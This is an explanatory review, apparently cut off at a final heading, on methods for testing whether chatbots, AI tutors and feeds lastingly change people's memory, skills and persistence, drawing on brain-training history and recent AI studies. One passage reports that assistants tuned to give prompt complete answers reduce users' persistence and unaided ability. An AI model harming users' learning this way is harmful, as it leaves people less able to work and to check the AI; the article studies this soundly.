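# How to find out whether AI-shaped environments change people's cognition for good

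## The question and the background it needs

A student does a term's algebra homework with a chatbot, and the homework improves. A year later, working without the chatbot, does the student solve more problems than if they had never used it, fewer, or about the same number? The homework marks cannot answer this because they measure what the student and the chatbot did together.

Researchers studying the lasting cognitive effects of AI ask the same question about a much wider range of people and products. An AI-shaped environment is a setting whose content or responses an AI system generates, selects or adapts, such as a chatbot, a tutoring program, an adaptive game or a personalised feed. The relevant parts of cognition are memory, attention, reasoning, particular skills like programming or writing, and persistence, meaning how long someone keeps at a hard problem. Persistence depends as much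 on motivation as on ability, but it matters here because a person who gives up early gets less practice and so learns less.

Aided performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the AI. A lasting effect is a difference in unaided performance that exposure caused and that is still present at a stated time after the exposure ended. The time matters because a drop that lasts an afternoon is a very different finding from one that lasts a decade.

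In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) put the distinction to employers by asking, roughly, whether staff would manage as well as they had before the assistant arrived if it went down for a week. Most of the evidence in the review covers periods of minutes to weeks. In March 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* that no study following the same people over time had yet shown what generative AI does to learning. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was then announcing a set of tools to measure it.

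### How exposure could change a person

The most discussed route is the loss of practice. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to reduce the mental work a task requires, as people routinely do with shopping lists. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, give the example of a calculator, which does adults little or no harm because they already know arithmetic. It could do more harm to a child who has yet to learn long division. Riva and colleagues see the danger in offloading the practice that builds a skill, which offloading a task does not always involve.

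Where AI does replace practice, a learner may fail to gain a skill (missed learning), and someone already competent may lose some of the skill they had (skill loss). Skill loss is usually called "deskilling", though writers often use that word for beginners too. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect skills to decline gradually and partially, which would make the process hard to detect in a short study.

AI can also add practice or improve it. An AI tutor can offer a hint, wait for an attempt and then explain the mistake, which a textbook cannot do. Riva and colleagues describe one experiment in which AI harmed learning and one in which it helped. In the first, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the control group in an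 exam without it. In the second, Kestin and colleagues found that 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Both teams used GPT-4, so the underlying model is unlikely to explain the difference. The design of the tutor is a likelier cause, since a version that gave hints largely removed the loss in the school experiment. Kestin and colleagues tested their students straight after each lesson, and neither result shows how students performed a year later.

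Exposure might also change people's habits of effort and checking without changing their skills. People who get used to instant answers may lose patience with problems that take ten minutes, and people who come to trust an assistant may stop looking for its mistakes. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Riva and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in generative AI reported doing less critical thinking. The survey collected self-reports at one time, so it cannot show whether the confidence or the reduced critical thinking came first. Exposure could also make people check more, since a user who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may be more careful from then on.

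Finally, AI can influence what a person attends to. A feed selects what appears on the screen before the reader makes any choice. Some theorists call this layer "System 0" because it comes before the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists label System 1 and System 2. Riva and colleagues note that influence at this stage is harder to notice and question. There is little evidence on this route. None of the main empirical studies in their review measured attention as an outcome, though they were looking for studies of learning and judgment, not feeds.

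Several routes can affect one person at once. The algebra student may get better explanations but do fewer problems, and a test a year later would measure only the combined effect.

### Why researchers on AI risk take an interest

Developers tune assistants to be helpful, which in practice has meant giving prompt and complete answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, call current systems "short-sighted collaborators", unlike a good mentor, who notices when a student has stopped learning and declines to solve the next problem. In their experiments, people who lost the AI after a short session solved fewer problems than people who had never had it. If such effects build up, the harm would come from a product working as its makers intended, without any malicious user.

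Few AI safety papers study harm to people's cognition. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found more than 2,000 on AI safety, but only 10 on threats to cognition or mental health and none on deskilling. The gap is wide even though a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and this one excluded education and psychology journals, where one would expect to find much of this work. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that such harms are less tangible than a violent image, which a reviewer can recognise on sight, and that companies have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

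Riva and colleagues also worry that as AI agents take on longer tasks, the abilities people need to supervise, correct or replace them may be among the first to erode, though this is a conjecture. Chalkidis and Søgaard conclude from the existing studies that over-reliance raises the risk of cognitive decline, which seems too strong. For instance, they write that continuous exposure to AI harmed the performance of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and Riva and colleagues point out that this design cannot establish that the AI was the cause.

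### How a study can isolate a cause

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of chatbots do worse in unaided exams. Chatbots may have weakened their abilities, but it is just as possible that struggling students turn to chatbots for help. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about video games. Experienced players do better on some tests of attention, but people with quick reactions may take up gaming because they are good at it.

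Random assignment deals with this by using chance to determine who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be roughly alike in ability, motivation and home life, and in things nobody thought to measure. The group that doesn't get the AI is the control group, and it shows what would have happened anyway. This comparison is needed because students get older, have more lessons and get used to the test, so a rise in their scores over a year doesn't by itself show that the AI had an effect.

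A passive control group carries on as usual. An active control group does another plausible activity for the same amount of time, which helps rule out attention from researchers or belief in the treatment as the cause of the result. A change caused by what participants believe the treatment will do is called an expectation effect. Good drug trials use blinding, which means that neither the patient nor the tester knows who got the real pill. People using a chatbot know they are using one, but whoever marks the test need not know which group a test paper came from.

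Because tests use different scales, researchers usually convert results into a standardised effect size, written d. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Say that a year after the homework experiment the control group averages 70 points on an algebra test, the former chatbot users average 66, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

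d = (66 − 70) / 10 = −0.4.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the control group would score above the average former chatbot user, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Many former chatbot users would still score higher than many controls.

A different sample of students would have given a somewhat different d, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 students in each group, the interval around −0.4 runs from about −0.68 to −0.12, so the data suggest harm, but its size is uncertain. With 25 in each group, it runs from about −0.96 to 0.16. That range includes a large harm, no effect and a small benefit, so a small study that "found no effect" may not have ruled out a large one.

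Effects also differ in how far they spread. Near transfer is an effect on tasks much like the one practised, and far transfer is an effect on tasks or abilities that share little with it. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of someone who studies algebra. Getting better at geometry would be near transfer, and getting better at Chinese would be far transfer. The boundary is a matter of judgment because there is no accepted theory of how to measure the similarity of two tasks.

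The question is old. Simons and colleagues recount how the psychologist William James, writing in 1890, tested whether exercise strengthens memory. James learned 158 lines of Victor Hugo at 50 seconds a line, spent many days memorising Milton, then needed 57 seconds a line to learn another 158 lines of Hugo. He admitted he was tired the second time, and he had four students try it, two of whom improved. With only five people and no control group, the experiment could not separate the effect of practice from fatigue or luck.

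### Brain training and action video games

The idea that mental exercise strengthens the mind in general came back as a consumer product in the early 2000s. Simons and colleagues trace the boom to a cluster of scientific papers and one game. The first results from ACTIVE, a large trial of cognitive training in older adults, appeared in 2002. A year later, Green and Bavelier argued in a paper that playing action video games was "capable of radically altering visual attentional processing". Nintendo launched *Brain Age* in 2005, and the game and its sequel sold 34 million copies. One market research firm estimated that sales of "digital brain health" products grew from $210 million in 2005 to $1.3 billion in 2013.

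*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes an experiment that tested whether memory training could raise intelligence. Volunteers practised a demanding memory task for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days, while the program adjusted its difficulty to each of them. Afterwards they did better on intelligence tests than the control groups. The control groups did no training, however, so expectation could explain some of the difference. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reported an attempt to repeat the result in 2013, with 20 sessions of training and a comparison group that practised a different adaptive task. Improvement on the trained tasks lasted at least six months, but none of it carried over to the untrained tests.

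By 2014 scientists were publicly disagreeing about whether brain training works. More than 70 of them signed the Stanford Center on Longevity's *A Consensus on the Brain Training Industry from the Scientific Community* (2014), objecting that companies were selling "small, narrow, and fleeting advances" as general and lasting ones. Two months later 133 scientists and practitioners replied that dozens of randomised trials had documented real benefits, some of them in everyday life. Both groups agreed that the advertising was often exaggerated. Simons and colleagues thought the remaining disagreement came partly from different standards of evidence, so they set out their own standards and applied them to the studies that promoters of brain training cited. They found extensive evidence of improvement on the trained tasks, less on closely related tasks, and little on distant tasks (far transfer)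 or in daily life. No study met all of their standards. Later pooled analyses, summarised by Gobet and Sala, found about zero far transfer when the control group was active.

In January 2016 the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Lumos Labs, the company behind the Lumosity games. The FTC alleged that the company had promised better performance at work and school and protection against dementia, and had told customers that science proved it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) reproduces advertisements describing studies offered as proof. One study followed 23 survivors of childhood cancer through 40 sessions, with no mention of a control group. Another covered 1,392 school pupils and compared those who trained with a passive control group, who had their ordinary lessons.

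Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million, and the court suspended the rest of a $50 million judgment because of the company's finances. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the company and its founders neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court did not rule on the science. The order required any future claim about school, work, sport, ageing or illness to be supported by human testing that was "randomized, adequately controlled, and blinded to the maximum extent practicable". Alsever (2016), in *A Crackdown on Companies Claiming They Can Improve Your Brain?*, counted deceptive-marketing actions against four companies in the field within a year.

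### What AI studies inherit

Lumosity was itself an AI-shaped environment, if "AI" is read generously. According to the FTC, an algorithm could choose each user's games based on past performance, and most of the games grew harder as the player improved. Testing present-day AI products raises some of the same problems as testing brain-training games. Players of a memory game get better at that game, and students with a chatbot write better essays with the chatbot. These improvements are easy to demonstrate and easy to mistake for a change in the person. In both cases, participants know which treatment they are getting, and companies with products to sell do some of the measuring. The Stanford Center on Longevity's signatories warned against relying on a single study by researchers with a financial interest, and asked for replication by independent teams with independent funding.

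Brain training was promoted with promises of improvement, whereas AI has prompted both promises and alarms, and weak study designs can support an alarm as easily as a promise. The Stanford Center on Longevity's signatories listed what a credible test of brain games would have to establish: whether a gain covers a whole ability or only one specific skill, whether it persists, whether it shows up in real life, and how much of it motivation and expectation explain. The same criteria apply to a loss. For example, a student whose chatbot is taken away halfway through a session may do badly on the next few problems out of annoyance, or because the way of working has suddenly changed, and may be back to normal by the next morning.

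## What to measure: aided work, unaided ability and brain activity

Researchers could test that student at four points, and the results might well conflict. The homework measures aided performance. A test within minutes or a day of losing the chatbot measures immediate unaided performance, and a similar test weeks, months or years later measures delayed unaided performance. The fourth measure is speed of relearning, which is how much practice the student then needs to get back to a given standard. It is worth measuring separately because people forget much of what they once knew well but relearn it quickly. Someone who learned French at school may fail a French test at forty and still overtake a beginner within two weeks.

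In the invented example below, two groups of students spend a term on probability problems, one with a chatbot and the other with a textbook. Scores are out of 100.

| Outcome | Chatbot group | Textbook group | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework in the last week, chatbot still available to its group | 88 | 71 | Chatbot |
| Test the next day, no chatbot | 57 | 66 | Textbook |
| Test six months later, no chatbot | 54 | 50 | Chatbot |
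| Hours of practice then needed to score 70 alone | 6 | 4 | Textbook |

The group with the better result changes from each row to the next. One possible explanation is that the chatbot group did badly the next day because they weren't used to working alone, then got used to it over six months of ordinary lessons and kept the understanding they had gained from the chatbot's explanations. The textbook group, on this explanation, drilled formulas, forgot many of them by the six-month test, and picked them up again quickly. Other explanations fit too, but anyone who had seen only one row would have a confident and incomplete answer to whether the chatbot helped.

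A lasting effect has to show up in the six-month test or in the hours of relearning. Those hours are harder to interpret for a student who never reached 70 alone, because that student is learning for the first time and six hours might be quite fast. Retraining gives students practice, so researchers have to give the six-month test before retraining starts.

### Aided work: the Bocconi trial

Aided work is the easiest of these outcomes to collect, since people produce it anyway. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), a team that included OpenAI researchers, measured it in a trial at Bocconi University in Italy, reported in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* In November 2025, 1,053 first-year students wrote recommendations of about 180 words on how to get the university's alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. The researchers randomly assigned classes to have access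 to ChatGPT, to play a short game beforehand that taught causal reasoning, to have both or to have neither. Twenty master's students, who did not know which group each text came from, scored the recommendations from 1 to 5.

Students with neither ChatGPT nor the causal-reasoning game averaged 2.09, and access to ChatGPT added 0.86. ChatGPT also brought students' recommendations closer to those of three experts (a marketing professor, a manager of the merchandise shop and a knowledgeable alumnus). The game did not raise scores, though it changed how students argued. The ChatGPT-only group and the group with neither had three classes each, so some of the 0.86 could reflect differences between classes. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it, since the four classes with both ChatGPT and the game showed a similar gain.

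Novices with ChatGPT hand in better answers to a standard marketing question. About half of their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for features such as the organisation, style and number of ideas in each text, and they interpret that half as better substance. They cannot say whether the students learned and retained any marketing knowledge or only obtained better output. A second merchandising problem a week later, without ChatGPT, would have helped show which.

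Asirvatham and colleagues also infer that people keep using a taught skill when a capable tool is available, but the data support this conclusion less well. Students who had both the game and ChatGPT still explained mechanisms and named conditions under which their plans would fail. But these students had just read a reminder to use what the game had taught them, and some may have told ChatGPT to include mechanisms and conditions. The text would look much the same, and the team acknowledge that they did not trace the thinking behind it.

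The trial's raters, using the same instructions throughout, also scored unaided work less consistently than aided work, a problem that any comparison of the two will face. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 for the ChatGPT-only group and 0.28 for the group with neither. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that texts resembling expert answers are easier to judge. Another possibility is that the unaided texts bunched near the bottom of the rating scale, since this agreement statistic falls when texts differ little from one another.

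### Why an unaided score might be low

Testing people without the AI removes one ambiguity but introduces several others. On the earlier algebra test, former chatbot users averaged 66 and the control group averaged 70. That gap has at least five possible causes: missed learning, skill loss, reduced effort, annoyance at losing the tool, or a changed way of working.

A test before the term starts separates missed learning from skill loss. If both groups averaged 60 on it, the chatbot users gained 6 points and the controls gained 10, so the chatbot users learned less than they might have. If both groups averaged 72, the chatbot users' average fell by 6 points and the controls' by 2. Researchers need the earlier test to tell these cases apart, and the two call for different remedies. A school can protect beginners by keeping AI out of early practice, but that doesn't help an experienced accountant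 whose skills are declining. Researchers should also look at individual changes, because an average can hide a mixture of weak students who gained and strong ones who declined.

To find out whether effort is the cause, researchers can offer a random half of each group money for correct answers, then compare the gap between the groups with and without payment. If payment lifts the former chatbot users from 66 to 70 and leaves the controls at 70, the chatbot users could do the algebra but weren't trying. If it lifts both groups by three points, the gap has some other cause. Time spent on each question and the number of blank answers are cheaper clues, though a student may leave a question blank because they are bored or because they don't know how to begin.

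If paying people for correct answers closes the gap, the gap is still worth reporting, because students aren't normally paid for correct homework. Testing with payment shows whether people have lost ability or are making less effort.

Annoyance at losing the AI should fade, so the simplest way to check whether it affected the results is to test people again the next day or the next week. Researchers can also tell participants at the start when they will lose access to the AI, or ask about their mood before the test. This problem matters most in experiments like those of Liu and colleagues, where people lost the AI in the middle of a session.

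A changed way of working is harder to spot. A student who has spent a term with a chatbot may habitually write a rough first attempt and wait for a correction, which works well with a chatbot but very badly in an exam. Written working, screen recordings or asking students to think aloud would reveal this habit. So would a warm-up of ten unaided problems before the test. If the gap disappears after the warm-up, the students knew the algebra and needed a few minutes to change their approach. The control group needs the same warm-up, because the ten problems are also practice.

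### Tests and their weaknesses

Even a well-timed test is a poor measure if its scores are mostly noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Researchers often estimate it from how strongly people's scores on the test's items correlate. In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave graduate students a critical-thinking questionnaire before and after a semester with an AI teaching partner. Its estimated reliability was 0.64 the first time and 0.91 the second.

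Low reliability shrinks a standardised effect, because the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. A true d of −0.4 would come out at about −0.32 (−0.4 × √0.64) on a test as noisy as the first questionnaire, and about −0.38 on one as consistent as the second. A noisy test therefore makes both harms and benefits look smaller, and makes a result of "no effect" less informative.

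A control group accounts for practice effects, the gains people make from retaking a test, if both groups benefit equally. They may not if, for instance, the chatbot users ask the chatbot to explain the questions after the first test. Researchers can reduce this problem by using parallel forms, two versions of a test with different questions of the same difficulty. Half of each group takes version A first and version B later, and the other half takes them in the opposite order. If B is slightly easier, the difference then affects both groups in the same way.

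Participants may secretly use AI on a test meant to measure their unaided ability, a problem that earlier research on cognitive training hardly had to consider. Suppose a fifth of the former chatbot users secretly use a chatbot on the algebra test at home, and each gains 20 points. Their group's average rises by 4 points, from 66 to 70, and the results no longer show the harm. Cheating in the control group would instead exaggerate the harm. But people who are used to working with AI are probably more likely to use it on the test, so researchers are more likely to miss a real loss than to exaggerate one.

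Unaided ability can be measured with supervised tests, in a room with a proctor and no phones. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor over ten years. Time spent on problems that a chatbot could easily answer fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, and students later did worse on supervised test items. Unsupervised homework could have hidden that decline, since a student who copies an answer gets it right.

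### What people report about themselves

Questionnaires are much cheaper than supervised tests, and they reach people at work. Lee and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of real tasks for which the workers had used generative AI. According to Ru's summary in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), the workers reported that their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting AI output together, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

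This is useful evidence about how aided work is changing but poor evidence about lost ability, because a worker who puts less thought into a report written with AI may be just as able to write one alone. The association between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may also exist simply because people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less critical thinking with or without it.

By surveying the same people more than once, researchers can check whether heavier AI use comes before a growing sense of decline or follows it. Subramanya and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in two waves about perceived skill atrophy, the sense that one's own skills are fading. But people who read alarming news about AI between the waves might feel that they were declining without having lost anything. Ru describes a three-wave survey by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that has the same limit, because its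 outcomes were people's perceptions of their own thinking. Zhu and colleagues claimed only associations.

Such perceptions don't always match ability. Romero (2026) notes in *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* that, in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the students whose exam marks suffered did not perceive any reduction in their learning, so a survey of those students would have missed the harm.

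Self-reports can also suggest a gain that may not be there. Zahra and colleagues studied 20 students across two courses and found that self-rated AI literacy rose over the semester. Scores on three factual questions about the course, asked in only one of the two courses, did not rise. Zahra and colleagues suspect that the students grew more confident but not more capable, though three questions are far too few to detect a modest gain in knowledge. They also overstate the contrast when they write that everything that stayed flat was a measure of performance, because the students' ratings of their own critical thinking and awareness of their thinking stayed flat too.

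### The MIT essay study

If people are poor judges of their own thinking, one alternative is to measure brain activity directly. The best-known attempt is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study in which 54 people from Boston-area universities wrote short essays. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools, and each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. For a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups returned and swapped conditions. The four sessions took place over four months.

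As the participants wrote, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp detect small changes in voltage. From these recordings they calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly the signal at one electrode is coupled to that at another. They calculated it for several frequency bands, from slower rhythms such as theta and alpha to faster ones such as beta. They also interviewed the participants, analysed the language of their essays, and had teachers and an AI system score the essays.

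Brain connectivity was strongest in the unaided writers, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Romero reports that it was up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group than in the unaided writers. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, and many struggled to quote from what they had written minutes before. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity while writing alone, while those who had switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT remembered more of their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues called the suspected harm from relying on ChatGPT "cognitive debt".

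#### What "cognitive debt" means

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to taking on debt because the team saves time now but has more work to do later. Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea to a person's reduced mental engagement. Storey has since used "cognitive debt" for a software team's fading shared understanding of its own system. The economic model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) defines the term as the stock of AI-assisted output that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone.

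Someone can have a debt in one of these senses but not in another. A beginner who publishes a working app written entirely by AI has a large debt in the economic model but has lost no skill. The word "debt" also implies later harm, and a study of lasting effects has to find out whether that harm occurs.

#### Criticism of the design and the statistics

The fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it, matters most for measuring ability but is also the weakest part of the study. If the 18 participants were split evenly into two groups of nine, the 95% confidence interval around the difference between the groups would extend at least 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Nobody wrote unaided in all four sessions, so there was no baseline for a fourth unaided essay.

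Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the participants had also seen the essay topics before, so familiarity could have affected both the writing and the EEG. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, the same calculation gives about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part.

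The EEG analysis involved many comparisons. Romero says the team used 32 electrodes, which make 992 directed pairs in each frequency band, and Stanković and colleagues report that the team ran up to 1,000 separate analyses. If there were no real differences, about 50 of every 1,000 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% threshold. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish how strictly or consistently they did so.

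Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the reporting. In the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately in the fourth session than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion section reports the reverse. When they counted significant connections in the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more than the unaided writers, contrary to the headline pattern. The search group could quote their essays about as well as the unaided writers, which does not fit well with the idea that each step up in outside help adds to cognitive debt.

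#### Why lower connectivity need not mean lost ability

Even if a larger study without these problems found the same pattern during the first three sessions, it would still only show what people's brains did while ChatGPT was helping. Composing an essay and editing a chatbot's draft are different activities, so we should expect different recordings. Similarly, people who take the lift use their legs less than people who take the stairs, but we would have to ask them to climb to find out whether their legs had weakened.

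The poor quoting has a similar explanation. People cannot easily quote a sentence they did not write, and failing to remember one essay is very different from having a worse memory. Stanković and colleagues argue that testing whether people understood their essays' arguments would have been more informative. The participants did answer questions about their arguments, but Kosmyna and colleagues did not report the results.

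Unaided writing in the fourth session is a better test, but lower connectivity there is still ambiguous. Stanković and colleagues suggest that it may reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation, all of which can also complicate the interpretation of a low test score. It might also mean that the brain is doing the task with less effort. The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists among the study's limitations the lack of an analysis of signal strength, which could have provided evidence about neural efficiency. To show a lost ability, researchers would need to find that people's unaided essays had become worse over time, compared with those of a group that had kept writing unaided. An EEG difference might then help to explain the decline.

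#### Reception and follow-up

The study was presented to the public as evidence that ChatGPT makes people stupid. Its two lead researchers, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), asked journalists in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". They were right to object, but their own abstract allowed the misreading. It reports that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and calling weaker connectivity underperformance assumes that more connectivity is better.

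Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that outside scientists urged caution from the start. Learning & the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap* observes that even habitual sceptics accepted the result, perhaps because it confirmed what they already believed and included brain data.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann said in 2025 that peer review had begun, but *PAUSE* still listed the paper as a preprint in September 2026. They had also collected data for a study of "vibe coding" (programming by telling an AI what you want), which would extend the work to a new task without repeating the essay experiment. Romero's compilation from April 2026 includes four other studies that recorded brain activity during AI use, but none of them is a replication either. In one, by Wang and colleagues, design students using AI tools showed higher concentration and did more creative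 work than students using traditional software. This result doesn't conflict with the essay result, because the tasks differed in so many ways, but together they make it hard to believe that AI use has a single characteristic effect on brain activity.

On lasting effects, the MIT study offers a hypothesis and uncertain results from a small fourth session. Its best-supported finding is that people who write with ChatGPT feel less ownership of the essay and remember less of its wording.

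### Is unaided ability the right yardstick?

Some people would argue that if AI will always be available, testing people without it makes as little sense as testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. They would judge people by how well they do with the tool, and by that measure the Bocconi students with ChatGPT were clearly better off. Ru's distinction between carrying out a task and governing it strengthens the objection. Someone may hand over the calculations and still decide what to calculate, what counts as a good answer and when to stop. That person would score poorly on an unaided arithmetic test, which would not measure how well they make those decisions.

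The most obvious reply is that tools are sometimes unavailable. Services go down, employers change suppliers, and some exams and meetings don't allow chatbots. How much this matters depends on the work. A hospital ward that can't function for an hour without its assistant has a serious problem even if that happens only once a year, whereas a marketing department can usually wait. For many everyday skills, the risk of an outage is a rather weak argument.

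A better reason to care about unaided ability is that people need it to check the AI's work. Romero describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, in which an AI was sometimes made to give wrong answers to reasoning problems. When it was wrong, people followed it about 80% of the time and did worse than people with no AI. *Cognitive Debt* includes the ability to verify in the unaided ability that AI use may weaken, so a person who lets that ability decline also loses the means of noticing the AI's mistakes.

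The experiments don't quite show that, however. If people with no AI did better on the same problems, then many of those who followed the wrong answer probably had the ability to find the right one but didn't use it. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* suggests this is because people consult a chatbot as an authority, while they treat what they find on the internet almost as their own knowledge. An ordinary unaided test would not detect this failure. Researchers who care about checking should test it directly, by giving people AI answers with known errors and counting how many they catch.

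The last reply is that missing one skill can make later ones harder to learn. A child who never masters long division will meet the same procedure again when dividing polynomials, and will have to learn two things at once. Even if AI divides the polynomials too, somebody has to understand enough to ask for the right thing, and nobody yet knows how much practice at the lower levels that understanding requires. The amount probably varies by subject. Most people need algebra to follow a proof, for example, whereas many drive well without knowing how an engine works.

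An experiment could settle part of this objection. One group would learn a skill with AI and another without it, and then both would do harder work with AI. The MIT study came close. Its unaided writers moved to ChatGPT in the fourth session, but the people who had been using ChatGPT had to stop in that same session, so the two groups never used it at the same time. If those who learned without AI later do better work with it, then unaided practice is worthwhile even for someone who will always have AI. If they do no better, the objector has a good case, at least for that skill.

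## Comparison groups and the effect of expectations

Researchers who compare learning with AI to learning without it have to decide what the group without AI does instead. That group might do nothing, work from a textbook, search the web or see a human tutor. The choice affects the size of the result and sometimes its direction, because each kind of comparison group rules out some explanations but not others.

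### What a control group removes

Suppose pupils play an adaptive attention game for ten weeks and their average score on an attention test rises by 12 points. Suppose we also know where the points came from, which a real researcher would not. Four came from having taken the test before, two from ten more weeks of growing up and going to school, two from the attention of friendly researchers, three from believing the game would work, and one from the game itself.

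Without a control group, researchers would attribute the players' entire 12-point gain to the game. A passive control group would gain six points from practice and the passing of time, leaving a difference of six. An active control group would also get the researchers' attention and gain eight, leaving four. If the active control group expected their own game to help just as much, the difference would shrink to one point, the game's true effect.

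Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the practice effect in *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention*. They gave 140 people a test in which they had to locate a triangle that appeared among squares for 21 milliseconds. People who had taken the test earlier in the same session did better than those who hadn't.

Test scores can change over time for reasons other than growing up. If researchers recruit people because they scored badly on a first test, many will score closer to the average on the second without any help, because their low scores were partly bad luck. The scores of a control group recruited in the same way will rise too.

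Passive and active control groups both vary in design. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) distinguishes passive controls who only take the tests from those who also do something undemanding, like reading pamphlets. Most active controls only loosely resemble the treatment. One study, for example, compared a difficult computerised card game with a computerised dice game. A stricter kind of active control copies the treatment but leaves out the one part that is supposed to work. Anguera and colleagues did this by comparing a game meant to train multitasking with a version that had only one task.

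An active control activity may also have effects of its own. In one of the studies Masurovsky reviewed, Perrot and colleagues had some older adults play Kawashima Brain Training, some play Super Mario Brothers and some play neither. The brain-training group did better than the Mario group on one test and worse on three others, and both did better on a test of reasoning than the group that played neither. The brain-training game therefore looks more useful when compared with no activity than when compared with Mario.

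The control activity can also be too easy, even if it takes as long as the training and uses the same computer. *Working Memory Training and Speech in Noise Comprehension in Older Adults* cites reviews that found no significant difference between active and passive control groups. One explanation it offers is that the placebo version of Cogmed, a memory-training program, took too little effort to control for the effort of the real training.

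### Why nobody can be blinded to a chatbot

Denkinger, Spano and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Expectations in Cognitive Training and Beyond*, explain that training studies have no equivalent of a drug trial's identical-looking pills, because two programs that looked the same and had the player do the same things would be the same program. Even in drug trials, patients can often guess from the side effects which pill they are taking.

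Researchers can still hide which activity they expect to work, and many training studies tell both groups that their activity might be beneficial. This is harder with a chatbot because many people arrive with a firm opinion of what chatbots do to the mind.

Adaptive games and feeds are a partial exception, because a player can't easily tell whether a game chooses the next level from their past performance or at random, and a reader may not notice whether a feed is personalised. Researchers could ask people to agree in advance to either version, then switch the adaptation off for a random half. This would isolate the AI's effect while both groups believe the same thing, which isn't possible when comparing a chatbot with a textbook.

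### When the two groups expect different things

Boot, Simons and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that an active control group is not enough to rule out placebo effects. If people in the treatment group expect to improve more than people in the control group, that expectation alone could produce the difference in their results. An active control rules this out only when both groups expect the same improvement on the same tests.

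Boot and colleagues illustrated the problem with action video games. Several studies had found that people who played fast-paced action games gained more on certain tests than people who played slower games. Boot's team asked people who had not taken part in those studies what they would expect each game to improve. According to Masurovsky, their answers predicted the studies' results.

The survey is a problem for the original studies because it shows that using another video game as the control had not made the groups' expectations equal. It doesn't show that those expectations caused the gains, because people sometimes predict effects correctly. Most people would expect weightlifting to strengthen the arms more than chess does, and it would do so whatever they believed.

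Researchers were slow to act on the argument. Masurovsky examined 19 randomised studies of computerised training in healthy people aged 50 or over, published between 2016 and 2018. Nine had an active control group and four measured expectations. Six of the 19 reported far transfer, the most commercially valuable result. Five of those six had no active control group, and none of the six measured expectations.

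The count comes from one person's search of one database, and it uses a strict definition of an active control. Masurovsky classed computer lessons as a passive control because people would be unlikely to expect a spreadsheet course to improve their cognition, although the researchers who used those lessons called them an "active placebo". Under a looser definition, a few more of the 19 studies would count as having an active control, but the number that measured participants' expectations would stay the same.

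### Recruitment flyers and rigged tests

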